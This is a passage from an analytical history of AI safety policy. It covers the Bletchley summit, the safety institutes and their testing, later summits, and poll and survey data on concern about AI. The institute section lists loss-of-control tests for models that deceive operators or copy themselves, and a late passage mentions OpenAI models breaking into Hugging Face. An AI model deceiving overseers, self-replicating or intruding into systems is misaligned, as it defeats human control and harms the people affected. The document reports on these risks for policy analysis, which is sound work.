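The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the country house where Turing and I. J. Good had worked on German codes during the war. Ministers and officials came from 27 other countries and the EU. Kamala Harris, Ursula von der Leyen, António Guterres and the Italian prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, attended, but most other heads of government did not. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Musk represented the companies. The government also invited academics and research bodies, including the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, according to ADS's *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*.

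Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and researchers told Sunak in an open letter that it was a "missed opportunity" and that he had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Harris, the American vice president, took up a similar theme in London on the first day. She described an older man who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Whether AI safety includes the harms of AI already in use was an old dispute, and Harris had publicly taken the view that it does on a day when her hosts wanted to discuss frontier AI.

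The invitation to China caused the most controversy in Britain. Members of Sunak's party who saw China as a security threat opposed it, and his predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw it. They feared giving a rival a say in how democracies handle a sensitive technology. Sunak's team thought any agreement would mean far less without China, because Chinese companies were among the few that might build very advanced systems. The organisers were not sure China would accept, but it sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, and endorsed the Declaration.

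### What the governments signed

On the first day, 28 countries and the EU issued the Bletchley Declaration (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The signatories included the United States, China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. (New Zealand joined a year later.) They defined *frontier AI* as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, as well as narrower systems that could be just as harmful. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

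The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of risk. EU legislators used the same phrase in the recitals of the AI Act. The OECD's members had left loss of control out of their 2019 principles, so including it was a considerable change in what governments would endorse. The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence".

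The promises made on 1 November were modest. The signatories agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies for dealing with them, "recognising our approaches may differ". They assigned a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety to the developers of unusually powerful systems, and encouraged them to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They also agreed to support an international network of researchers and to meet again in 2024. They set no deadline for national policies and no limit on what companies could build.

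That flexibility let the EU, which was about to regulate frontier models, sign the same text as Britain, which was not. The UK government presented the Declaration as an agreement on the risks and on how to work on them together. *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* (Woollacott, 2023) reported calls for greater specificity. Peter Kyle, the Labour opposition's technology spokesman, called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned of grave dangers and then declined to act on them.

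### A report without recommendations

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and the British government asked Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Academics would write it, a panel from the participating countries would advise them, and the new British institute would provide the staff. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports gave governments a model, Bengio's group would summarise existing research rather than conduct its own. It was not to recommend policy.

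An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full edition, by then called the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025. It did not settle the main argument. Bengio and his colleagues recorded that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others think it has a modest probability but deserves attention because it would be so severe. The report gave governments an account of the disagreement that neither a company nor a campaign group had written, and it gave those that could not afford their own experts somewhere to start. A second edition followed in February 2026.

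### What the institutes could and could not do

On 2 November Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still as chair. The science department kept the taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in public services and building up Britain's own AI industry (Markson, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, 2023). In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity" and quoted Good's remark that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously.

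The institute's mission was to make sure that fast or unforeseen progress in AI did not catch Britain, or humanity, by surprise. It would do research, share information with other governments, and above all test models, in four areas:

| Area | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Misuse | Whether a model helps people to commit cybercrime, make biological or chemical weapons, or spread disinformation |
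| Effects on society | Bias, manipulation, loss of privacy and damage to democracy |
| Safeguards | How easily an attacker can get round a model's restrictions |
| Loss of control | Whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt when people try to intervene |

Officials wanted the state to do this testing for two reasons. First, companies were running most of the existing tests on their own products, and nobody outside could check the results. Second, some tests require secret knowledge. To find out whether a chatbot's instructions for a weapon would work, a tester has to know how to build the weapon, and governments do not share that knowledge with software companies.

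The institute was not a regulator. It had no legal right to see a model, could not order a company to fix one, would not certify one as safe, and took no responsibility for release decisions. techUK (2024), a trade association, described the institute's tests as early warnings, with many of the methods and some of the results kept secret. Secrecy makes it harder for companies to train a model to pass the tests, but also for the public to judge them.

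There is a good technical reason not to certify. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it cannot easily show that the model is unable to. Suppose a model gives useful help with a forbidden request once in every 100 attempts. The chance that testers make 100 attempts and never see it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so more than a third of such tests would find nothing, while a model with millions of users would give that help many times. Testers may also simply fail to find the instructions that bring out a model's full ability.

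Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute on 1 November. It was part of NIST, the standards agency, and wrote guidance on testing and evaluated models. Like the British institute, it could not block a release. Paul Christiano, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), joined it in April 2024 as head of AI safety. The American institute always had much less money than the British one. By late 2026 its successor was receiving about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

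Neither institute could demand access to models, so both relied heavily on an agreement reached on the second day at Bletchley, when a smaller group of governments and the leading AI companies agreed to cooperate on testing models before and after release. China was not part of this group. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* describes the British institute as the country's contribution to that agreement. The agreement was a statement of intentions, and companies were slow to act on it. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the big laboratories had still not let the British institute test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that August, and the two institutes jointly tested a new model from each company before the end of December.

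Jack Clark of Anthropic had expected a government testing body to go badly wrong, and was surprised to find one that "moves as quickly as a tech startup". His praise is better evidence of the institute's competence than of its independence, because the institute needs Anthropic's permission to examine the company and so has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

### The G7 and the United Nations

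Two other groups of governments were working on the same questions. At their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023, leaders of the G7, seven large rich democracies, started a process on generative AI, which produces text or images. On 30 October they published an eleven-point code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Much of it repeats the White House promises of July on testing, openness, security and labelling, and it is also voluntary. In February 2025 the OECD opened a system for companies to report how they follow the code, so outsiders can at least compare what companies claim to do.

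Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI on 18 July. Clark told the council that governments should not leave the development of AI to private companies alone. On 26 October, the day of Sunak's speech, Guterres announced an advisory body of 39 experts from around the world. Its final report, in September 2024, recommended an international scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly set one up in August 2025. The UN moved more slowly than the countries at Bletchley, but every member state had a voice. It also covered more subjects, including poor countries' lack of access to AI.

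### Who was left out

In *Governance fix?*, the technology policy scholar Inga Ulnicane (2025) compares the Hiroshima process, the OECD's reports on generative AI and the Bletchley summit. She judges them by the standards of "responsible innovation", which holds that the public should help decide what a technology is for, as well as be protected from its side effects. She finds that the initiatives overlap and largely cooperate, but that a few rich countries dominate them. The initiatives treat AI almost entirely as a set of risks to manage, hardly discuss its purpose, and give the public little to do. She calls this a "governance fix", a narrow, technocratic answer to a political question. She thinks it leaves the power of a few large companies mostly undisturbed, although governments could use public participation to reduce that power.

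The organisers had reasonable grounds for keeping the agenda short and inviting the companies. They wanted an agreement within two days on a subject that governments had never negotiated before, and a short agenda made this easier, as it had for the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975. They needed the companies to attend because only the companies could let anyone test their models. The signatories, who included governments from Africa, Asia and South America, also affirmed the importance of fairness, privacy and reducing bias before turning to frontier AI.

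This answers part of Ulnicane's criticism. Her complaint about rich countries applies much better to the G7 than to Bletchley. Her point about the public stands, because inviting Kenya's government is not the same as asking Kenyans, or the British, what they want from AI. Her charge that the summit favoured large companies is harder to judge. Sunak created the institute so that companies would not be the only judges of their own products, which would reduce their power, but he made the tests voluntary, so the companies could decide how much the institute saw.

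### From safety to action to impact

Britain co-hosted the next summit, in Seoul, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, promised to publish frameworks that define which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. As written, this was the strongest commitment of the summit series, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. Governments agreed to link their safety institutes in a network. China did not sign the Seoul Declaration.

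At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. JD Vance, the American vice president, said that he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity". The British government cited national security and doubts about "global governance", according to Invezz's *Lockstep with US?* (2025). Neither of the two summits after Bletchley therefore produced a declaration that both Washington and Beijing would sign. India called the fourth meeting, in New Delhi in February 2026, the AI Impact Summit and devoted much of it to using AI for economic development. Switzerland is to host the fifth in Geneva in 2027.

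Three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government, renamed the British body the AI Security Institute. He also gave it a new team on criminal misuse, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. In June the US renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by late 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the British name and the first new American name as a sharp turn away from safety, and argues that both bodies now deal only with security.

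When the government renamed Britain's AI safety institute, it announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias. The institute thus mainly gave up the work closest to AI ethics, and it kept its interest in loss of control. The trade unions and campaigners who had felt excluded from Bletchley therefore lost more from the change than the people who worried about extinction.

Labour had also promised at the 2024 election to bring in "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It had not done so by September 2025, when City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* described mounting criticism of the delay, and Britain still had no such law a year later. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers feared losing foreign investment.

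### The British institute in 2026

Instead of passing an AI law, Britain tested models through its AI Security Institute. In 2026 the institute compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. On cybersecurity tasks, recent open models, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro, did about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The gap matters for every policy that depends on a few large companies, because a company can monitor how customers use a closed model and cut them off, but nobody can recall an open one. If the measurements are right, a dangerous ability that first appears behind a company's safeguards will be available without them about half a year later. The institute has also run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people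 and expanded its joint research with Google DeepMind.

In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, closer to his own staff. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, warned that civil servants leave when ministers reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. In October, after the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, the government promised the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In the same week Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew.

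At the end of November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham about AI that builds its own successors. In their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him they believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They added that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and spoke of a tipping point. The institute's original mission was to prevent surprise, and the letter did roughly what its founders intended by giving a prime minister a warning from people who had tested the models themselves and did not sell any.

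Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI when Britain chairs it in 2027. In March the think tank Chatham House (2026) proposed that governments give AI safety institutes formal powers to respond in a crisis, with conditions for using those powers set in advance and democratic oversight of their use. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham has asked the companies to be transparent and is "offering" them the institute's help with independent tests.

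## How public and political attention grew, measured

Burnham's reading of a warning about AI to a parliamentary committee suggests that attention has grown, but does not show when or among whom. Researchers have counted newspaper articles, polled the public, searched parliamentary records and surveyed AI specialists, but no series tracks attention to AI safety alone across the whole decade. Some measure attention to AI in general, some stop too early, and some have only two data points, so dating the change requires combining several.

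### Newspapers

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) drew on more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016. Fast and Horvitz (a Microsoft researcher who helped organise the Puerto Rico conference) picked out over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. The list included the fear that people would lose control of powerful AI.

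The share of articles that discussed AI rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty-year period. But by the end, the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control had more than tripled since the 1980s. Complaints that AI was progressing too slowly peaked in 1988 and then became rarer.

The figures for loss of control are based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, so a handful of articles could produce a visible rise. Fast and Horvitz also counted a paragraph as a mention if just one of the three workers ticked the box. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, a single tick was right 81% of the time. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but missed 41% of the real cases. If the same error rate applied to loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. They also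 checked the trend by training a program on the workers' answers and running it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where it found a similar rise.

The rise in the press began before Bostrom's book, and Bostrom, Hawking and Musk added to it. A 2009 article quoted in the paper describes scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to loss of control. Their debate was part of the panel that Horvitz himself had chaired with Selman.

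Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, continued the count to 8 June 2023 by searching a news database for English-language articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found over 2,000 since 2005, with a clear upturn from about 2017. About 200 were in British newspapers, the first in 2007. A search like this misses articles that use "extinction" or "doom" instead, and includes some about AI as an existential risk to a publisher, for example. Nerlich follows science in the news closely, but she had not heard "alignment" used about AI when she started writing.

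*How apocalypse became a secular as well as religious idea*, published in The Conversation, reports a search of three leading American newspapers from 1980 to 2023 for the word "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic". Excluding religion and entertainment, the search found 9,380 articles that linked the word to nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was almost absent until after 2015 and did not overtake nuclear war until 2023. This seems to contradict the earlier study, but Fast and Horvitz measured a share of AI articles, and a small share of a small number of articles can triple and still be very few articles.

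ChatGPT changed the amount of coverage more than its tone. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used a program that sorts phrases by the kind of situation they describe, such as a warning or a risk. The share of AI articles with at least one phrase about danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that Swedish articles about AI's short-term risks increased sharply from January 2023, while those about long-term risks increased less. Most of the Swedish AI articles it studied made no argument about risk.

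### What the public said

Monmouth University asked Americans the same questions by telephone in 2015 and 2023, and one of them repeated a question from a different pollster's survey in 1987. The figures come from Monmouth University Polling Institute's *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015) and Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023):

| Answer | 1987 | April 2015 | January 2023 |
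|---|---|---|---|
| AI would do more harm than good | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| About equal harm and good | 29% | 43% | 46% |
| AI would do more good than harm | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Very or somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race | No figure | 44% | 55% |
| Had heard "a lot" about recent developments | No figure | 12% | 35% |

The share expecting more harm than good hardly moved in 36 years, but worry about human existence rose by 11 points. Monmouth spoke to 1,005 people in 2015 and 805 in 2023, and gave margins of error of 3.1 and 5.7 points. The margin for the difference between the two polls is therefore about

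√(3.1² + 5.7²) ≈ 6.5 points

so the increase is probably real. But two readings eight years apart cannot show whether it followed Bostrom's book, ChatGPT or something in between. News coverage may not explain it either, since in both years people who had heard a lot about AI were about as worried as those who had heard little.

In 2015, 54% of people with no education beyond high school were worried, compared with 28% of college graduates. Legislators, officials and journalists decide what governments discuss, and most of them are college graduates. If they resembled other graduates, they were less worried than the public.

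The political scientist Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, Zhang told the Future of Life Institute. 31% supported developing machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person, and 27% opposed it, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's summary. AI Impacts reported that 12% expected the outcome to be "extremely bad", an option that mentioned human extinction, and 5% expected it to be "extremely good". The researchers also showed some respondents a message about AI's threat to humanity, but the message did not change the policies they preferred.

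The best annual series is from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life leaves them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center reports these answers:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
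| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The samples are large, and the latest, in June 2026, had 3,488 adults and a margin of error of 1.8 points. Nearly all the change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. However, the question is about daily life, so someone worried about their job or fake videos gives the same answer as someone worried about extinction.

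### How the question shapes the answer

In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Critics on social media objected that earlier questions, including one about the pause letter, had primed people to worry. YouGov repeated the poll with 1,000 people. It moved the pause question to the end, let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, and also asked about eight other dangers. Again, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity.

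That figure is less impressive when compared with concern about other dangers. Two thirds of the second sample were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, 53% about a pandemic, 52% about climate change, and 25% about an alien invasion. Only 43% had been concerned about human extinction when YouGov asked about it without naming a cause. Naming a cause evidently makes people more worried, since anyone worried that a particular cause will end humanity should also be worried that humanity will end.

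YouGov also tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with a plain question, 61% when the question described the fears expressed in the letter, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. But only about 333 people saw each version, so the margin of error for each result is around five points, and the test could have detected only a large effect.

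Bigger changes in wording do affect the answers. After the May statement, other researchers asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, and most respondents supported the statement. When the same researchers had offered verbal answers in an earlier survey, about two thirds of people chose "not at all likely". Even people who would otherwise dismiss the idea seem to give a number when asked for a percentage.

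Pollsters found a similar gap on regulation. In November 2022, 82% of Americans told a Harris poll for the research organisation MITRE that they supported government regulation of AI. Two months later, only 55% told a Monmouth poll that they favoured a federal agency for it, like the one that approves medicines. Opinion probably didn't change that much in two months, and many Americans may prefer rules to a new agency.

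In a May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of respondents said AI threatened humanity's future, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would help or threaten humanity, 54% chose "threaten" and 31% chose "help", according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity*. Neither question mentioned extinction, so respondents may have been thinking of other threats, such as mass unemployment.

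The Monmouth and YouGov polls disagree about which age group was more worried. In January 2023, Monmouth found that 61% of people aged 55 and over were worried, compared with 46% of those under 35. In April, YouGov found that 30% of people aged 65 and over were concerned, compared with 60% of those under 30. Monmouth telephoned a random sample, while YouGov used a panel of online volunteers, which may explain part of the difference.

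### Parliaments

Stanford University's AI Index counts mentions of "artificial intelligence" in the records of national legislatures. Its 2024 edition reported 1,247 mentions in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, had the most in 2023. The next edition, covering 75 countries, reported a further rise of about 21% in 2024 and a ninefold increase since 2016. Members of the US Congress introduced 88 AI-related bills in 2022 and 181 in 2023.

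The number of AI-related laws passed did not rise with public attention in 2023. The AI Index's 2024 edition counted one such law across 128 countries in 2016, 39 in 2022 and 28 in 2023. A law usually takes more than a year to pass, so legislators had voted on most of the 2022 laws before ChatGPT was released, and most of the 2023 laws were under discussion before anyone called for a pause.

These counts all cover AI in general, not AI safety specifically. A question about hospital scanning software counts as much as a speech about extinction, and a law funding AI courses in schools counts as much as the EU's AI Act. Legislators were mentioning AI far more by 2023, which probably made it easier to raise its more extreme dangers. Finding out how often anyone did so would require reading the speeches.

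### Researchers

AI Impacts has asked authors at leading AI conferences the same core questions several times since 2016, which makes its surveys more useful for tracking change than the single polls by Müller and Bostrom and Etzioni:

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year with a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
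| Median chance that the long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Critch and Krueger (2020) noted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that answers to the first survey varied greatly, but most respondents expected such machines within a century. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date moved thirteen years earlier, while the median estimate of the chance of disaster stayed at 5%. Respondents may have thought that AI would not be more dangerous if it arrived earlier. People also favor round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% even when many individual answers change.

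*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2022 and 2023 surveys also asked about extinction directly. Some respondents gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Others gave the probability that "human inability to control" advanced AI would cause either outcome. The second question covers only one way that AI advances could do this, so its probability cannot be higher. Yet the median answer to this narrower question was 10% in both years, compared with 5% for the broader one. The researchers responded to a named cause in the same way as YouGov's respondents.

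Forecast dates depend even more on the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance to the full automation of every occupation until 2116. The two events sound nearly the same, yet the dates are 69 years apart, so they are little evidence of when either will happen. A change in the answers to an identical question can still show that opinion has moved.

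Critics have also questioned whether the people who answer are representative. Tom Dietterich, a former AAAI president and FLI grant recipient, told *Scientific American* in January 2024 that he declined to take part because many of the questions were written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. If other sceptics did the same, the results overstate concern. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey that 524 of 2,652 conference authors answered in 2019 and 2020, checked for such a bias and found little cause for alarm. For example, men made up 91% of those who replied and 89% of those who did not. But groups with similar backgrounds can still hold different opinions about extinction.

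Self-selection can heavily skew survey results, as an extreme case shows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a slightly altered version of the extinction question. The average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the original. A conference survey is unlikely to be that skewed, but 85% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023 did not reply, so self-selection could still have affected its results.

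### People and money

Estimates of the field's size are rougher still. In 2013 MIRI employed one full-time researcher. In 2022 Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within effective altruism, estimated that about 400 people worked directly on existential risk from AI, with a likely range of 200 to 1,000. In 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated about 1,100 by counting the staff of each organisation, which misses academics and people who work alone. Because the two used different methods, comparing their figures gives only a rough idea of growth.

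80,000 Hours estimated 2020 spending on AI safety at about $50 million. Nobody has a reliable total for later years, partly because AI companies do not publish what they spend on safety and the line between safety work and ordinary product development is unclear.

Judging by individual gifts, funding depended as much on donors' fortunes as on public events. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, MIRI received several donations in 2017 from people who had become rich through cryptocurrency. Tallinn's giving, much of it to AI safety, rose to between $15 million and $20 million in 2021, mainly because the price of Ethereum had risen sharply. The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, became a major new funder in 2022 but disappeared that November when the exchange collapsed. ChatGPT came out the same month, so the field lost one of its largest donors just as the public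 began to take an interest in AI.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other concerns?

Critics of the 2023 statements claimed that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Two experiments used American participants, and the third used equal numbers from the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

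Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be. Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not reduce the ratings for present harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically doubtful 0.12 in the third. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and that the present harms were more likely.

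One result pointed the other way. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the seriousness of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none of them were true, tests at the usual 5% level would still be expected to give

69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5

false alarms. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of significance. They repeated the test with more people in the third experiment and found a rise of 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points, so the experiments leave room for a slight distraction but not for a large one.

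The participants were paid volunteers who read a few headlines once and answered immediately. Months of coverage might affect people differently. More importantly, a survey respondent can be concerned about everything, whereas a minister has to choose which bill to introduce. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutions, funding and regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential AI governance agendas can hide harms that researchers have already documented.

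The limited evidence about institutions suggests that present harms and extinction risk both gained attention. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the annual rate nearly quadrupled. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work largely on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, which then led to worry about extinction. If so, ChatGPT could have brought money to both camps. But these figures cannot show how much campaigners against present harms would have received without the talk of extinction.

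### The series and the milestones

| Milestone | What rose around that time | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* and the warnings of 2014 | Loss of control as a theme in the New York Times, though the rise had begun by 2009 | Articles linking AI to an apocalypse |
| FLI's letter and grants, 2015 | No rise that any series can separate from those of 2014 | Researchers' median chance of disaster, the same in 2016 as in 2022 |
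| Asilomar principles, 2017 | News articles on AI and existential risk | No yearly poll existed to show a change |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | News about AI, and the share of it that mentions danger | Pew's measure of concern, two weeks after the release |
| Statements of March and May 2023 | Pew's measure, and mentions of AI in parliaments | The number of AI laws passed that year |
| Executive order and Bletchley, autumn 2023 | Mentions in parliaments, which kept rising in 2024 | Pew's measure |

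The clearest rise in concern is the 14-point jump in Pew's surveys. Pew's December 2022 survey, which began twelve days after ChatGPT's release, found concern almost unchanged from a year earlier. By early August 2023, concern was above 50%. The months between the two surveys included Bing's threats, the release of GPT-4, both public statements and Hinton's resignation, and tens of millions of people tried a chatbot. Pew's data cannot separate these causes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that alarming headlines have a real but small effect, at least after a single reading, so the two statements probably did not cause the whole jump.

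The Asilomar conference has the weakest case of the apparent successes in the table. Nerlich attributes the upturn from 2017 to advances in deep learning and growing concern about the ethics of algorithms. Many of the articles she found from that year quote Musk, who could attract reporters without a conference.

Governments continued to act after 2023, while public concern stayed level. Pew's figure stayed between 50% and 52% through three more summits, the first European duties on general-purpose models and the repeal of Biden's order. Pew's latest interviews ended on 28 June 2026, about three weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

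## What the milestones have in common and where they differ

Public concern jumped in 2023, but the events that led governments to act span a decade and range from a book to a European law:

| Case | Organiser | Funder | Instrument | Main addition to research | Main addition to policy | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* and the warnings of 2014 | Bostrom; Hawking, Russell and Musk separately | Oxford's Martin school, for Bostrom's institute | Book and articles | The argument for the danger, in one place | A problem that officials had heard of | Still a reference point; MIRI's later book demands a halt |
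| Puerto Rico, the letter and the grants, 2015 | FLI | Tallinn, Musk, Open Philanthropy | Letter and grants | An agenda and 37 projects | Wording in an NSF call for research | FLI wants superintelligence banned until scientists agree that it is safe |
| New organisations, 2015–2021 | Altman, Musk, Russell, the Amodeis | Technology investors, companies, Open Philanthropy | Institutions | Problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could test | Companies with something to promise governments | OpenAI and Anthropic compete at the frontier |
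| Asilomar principles, 2017 | FLI | Musk, Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and others | Principles | Respectability | A resolution in California | Never binding |
| Government studies, 2016–2021 | The White House, Congress, the British Parliament and ministers | Taxpayers; Open Philanthropy for CSET | Reports and strategies | A place in the American research plan | Advice to monitor AI progress | Mostly overtaken by the measures of 2023 |
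| Statements of 2023 | FLI; the Center for AI Safety | Private donors, including Open Philanthropy | Letters | Little | Experts whom politicians could quote | No pause; new statements in 2025 and 2026 |
| American order and EU AI Act, 2023 | Biden; the EU's institutions | Taxpayers | Law | Tests that developers must run or report | Thresholds based on computation | Order revoked; EU rules in force |
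| Bletchley and the institutes, 2023 | The British and American governments | Taxpayers | Summit and institutions | Testing by the state; a shared scientific report | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Institutes renamed; fifth summit due in 2027 |

### A small cast

Open Philanthropy's money reached six of the eight cases, though it reached Biden's order only through RAND, which helped with the reporting rules. Tallinn funded or helped to found something in at least four cases, and Russell wrote, signed or organised something in at least four. The same names were likely to recur in a field this small, but it means there were fewer independent opinions than organisations. An official in 2023 who consulted CSET, RAND, the Center for AI Safety and Russell's centre at Berkeley would have heard from four organisations that had all taken money from Open Philanthropy. The shared funding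 does not make any of them wrong, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among separately funded organisations.

Several of the public documents came out of private meetings. FLI kept journalists out of its Puerto Rico conference and asked for discretion at Asilomar. The White House met four company heads before it announced their promises, and Sunak met three before he announced a summit. Privacy made it easier to speak frankly, but it also hid what the participants gave up to agree on the final text. The EU's last negotiations were private too, but Parliament and the Council had already published their positions, so anyone could compare those with the result.

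To win signatures, organisers also softened their description of the danger, their demands, or both. The 2015 letter softened both. The extinction statement of May 2023 described the danger starkly but called for no specific action. The pause letter was strong on both, and the heads of the three leading companies did not sign it. Softening the demand probably mattered more for policy. Sunak, who did not want to legislate, and von der Leyen, who was negotiating a law, could both quote the extinction statement because it did not commit them to anything.

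### What bound anyone, and what lasted

Before 2023 the organisers outside government rarely asked governments for anything specific, although in 2015 researchers called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The 2023 pause letter asked for a great deal. Of the measures in the table, only Biden's order and the EU Act placed legal duties on developers.

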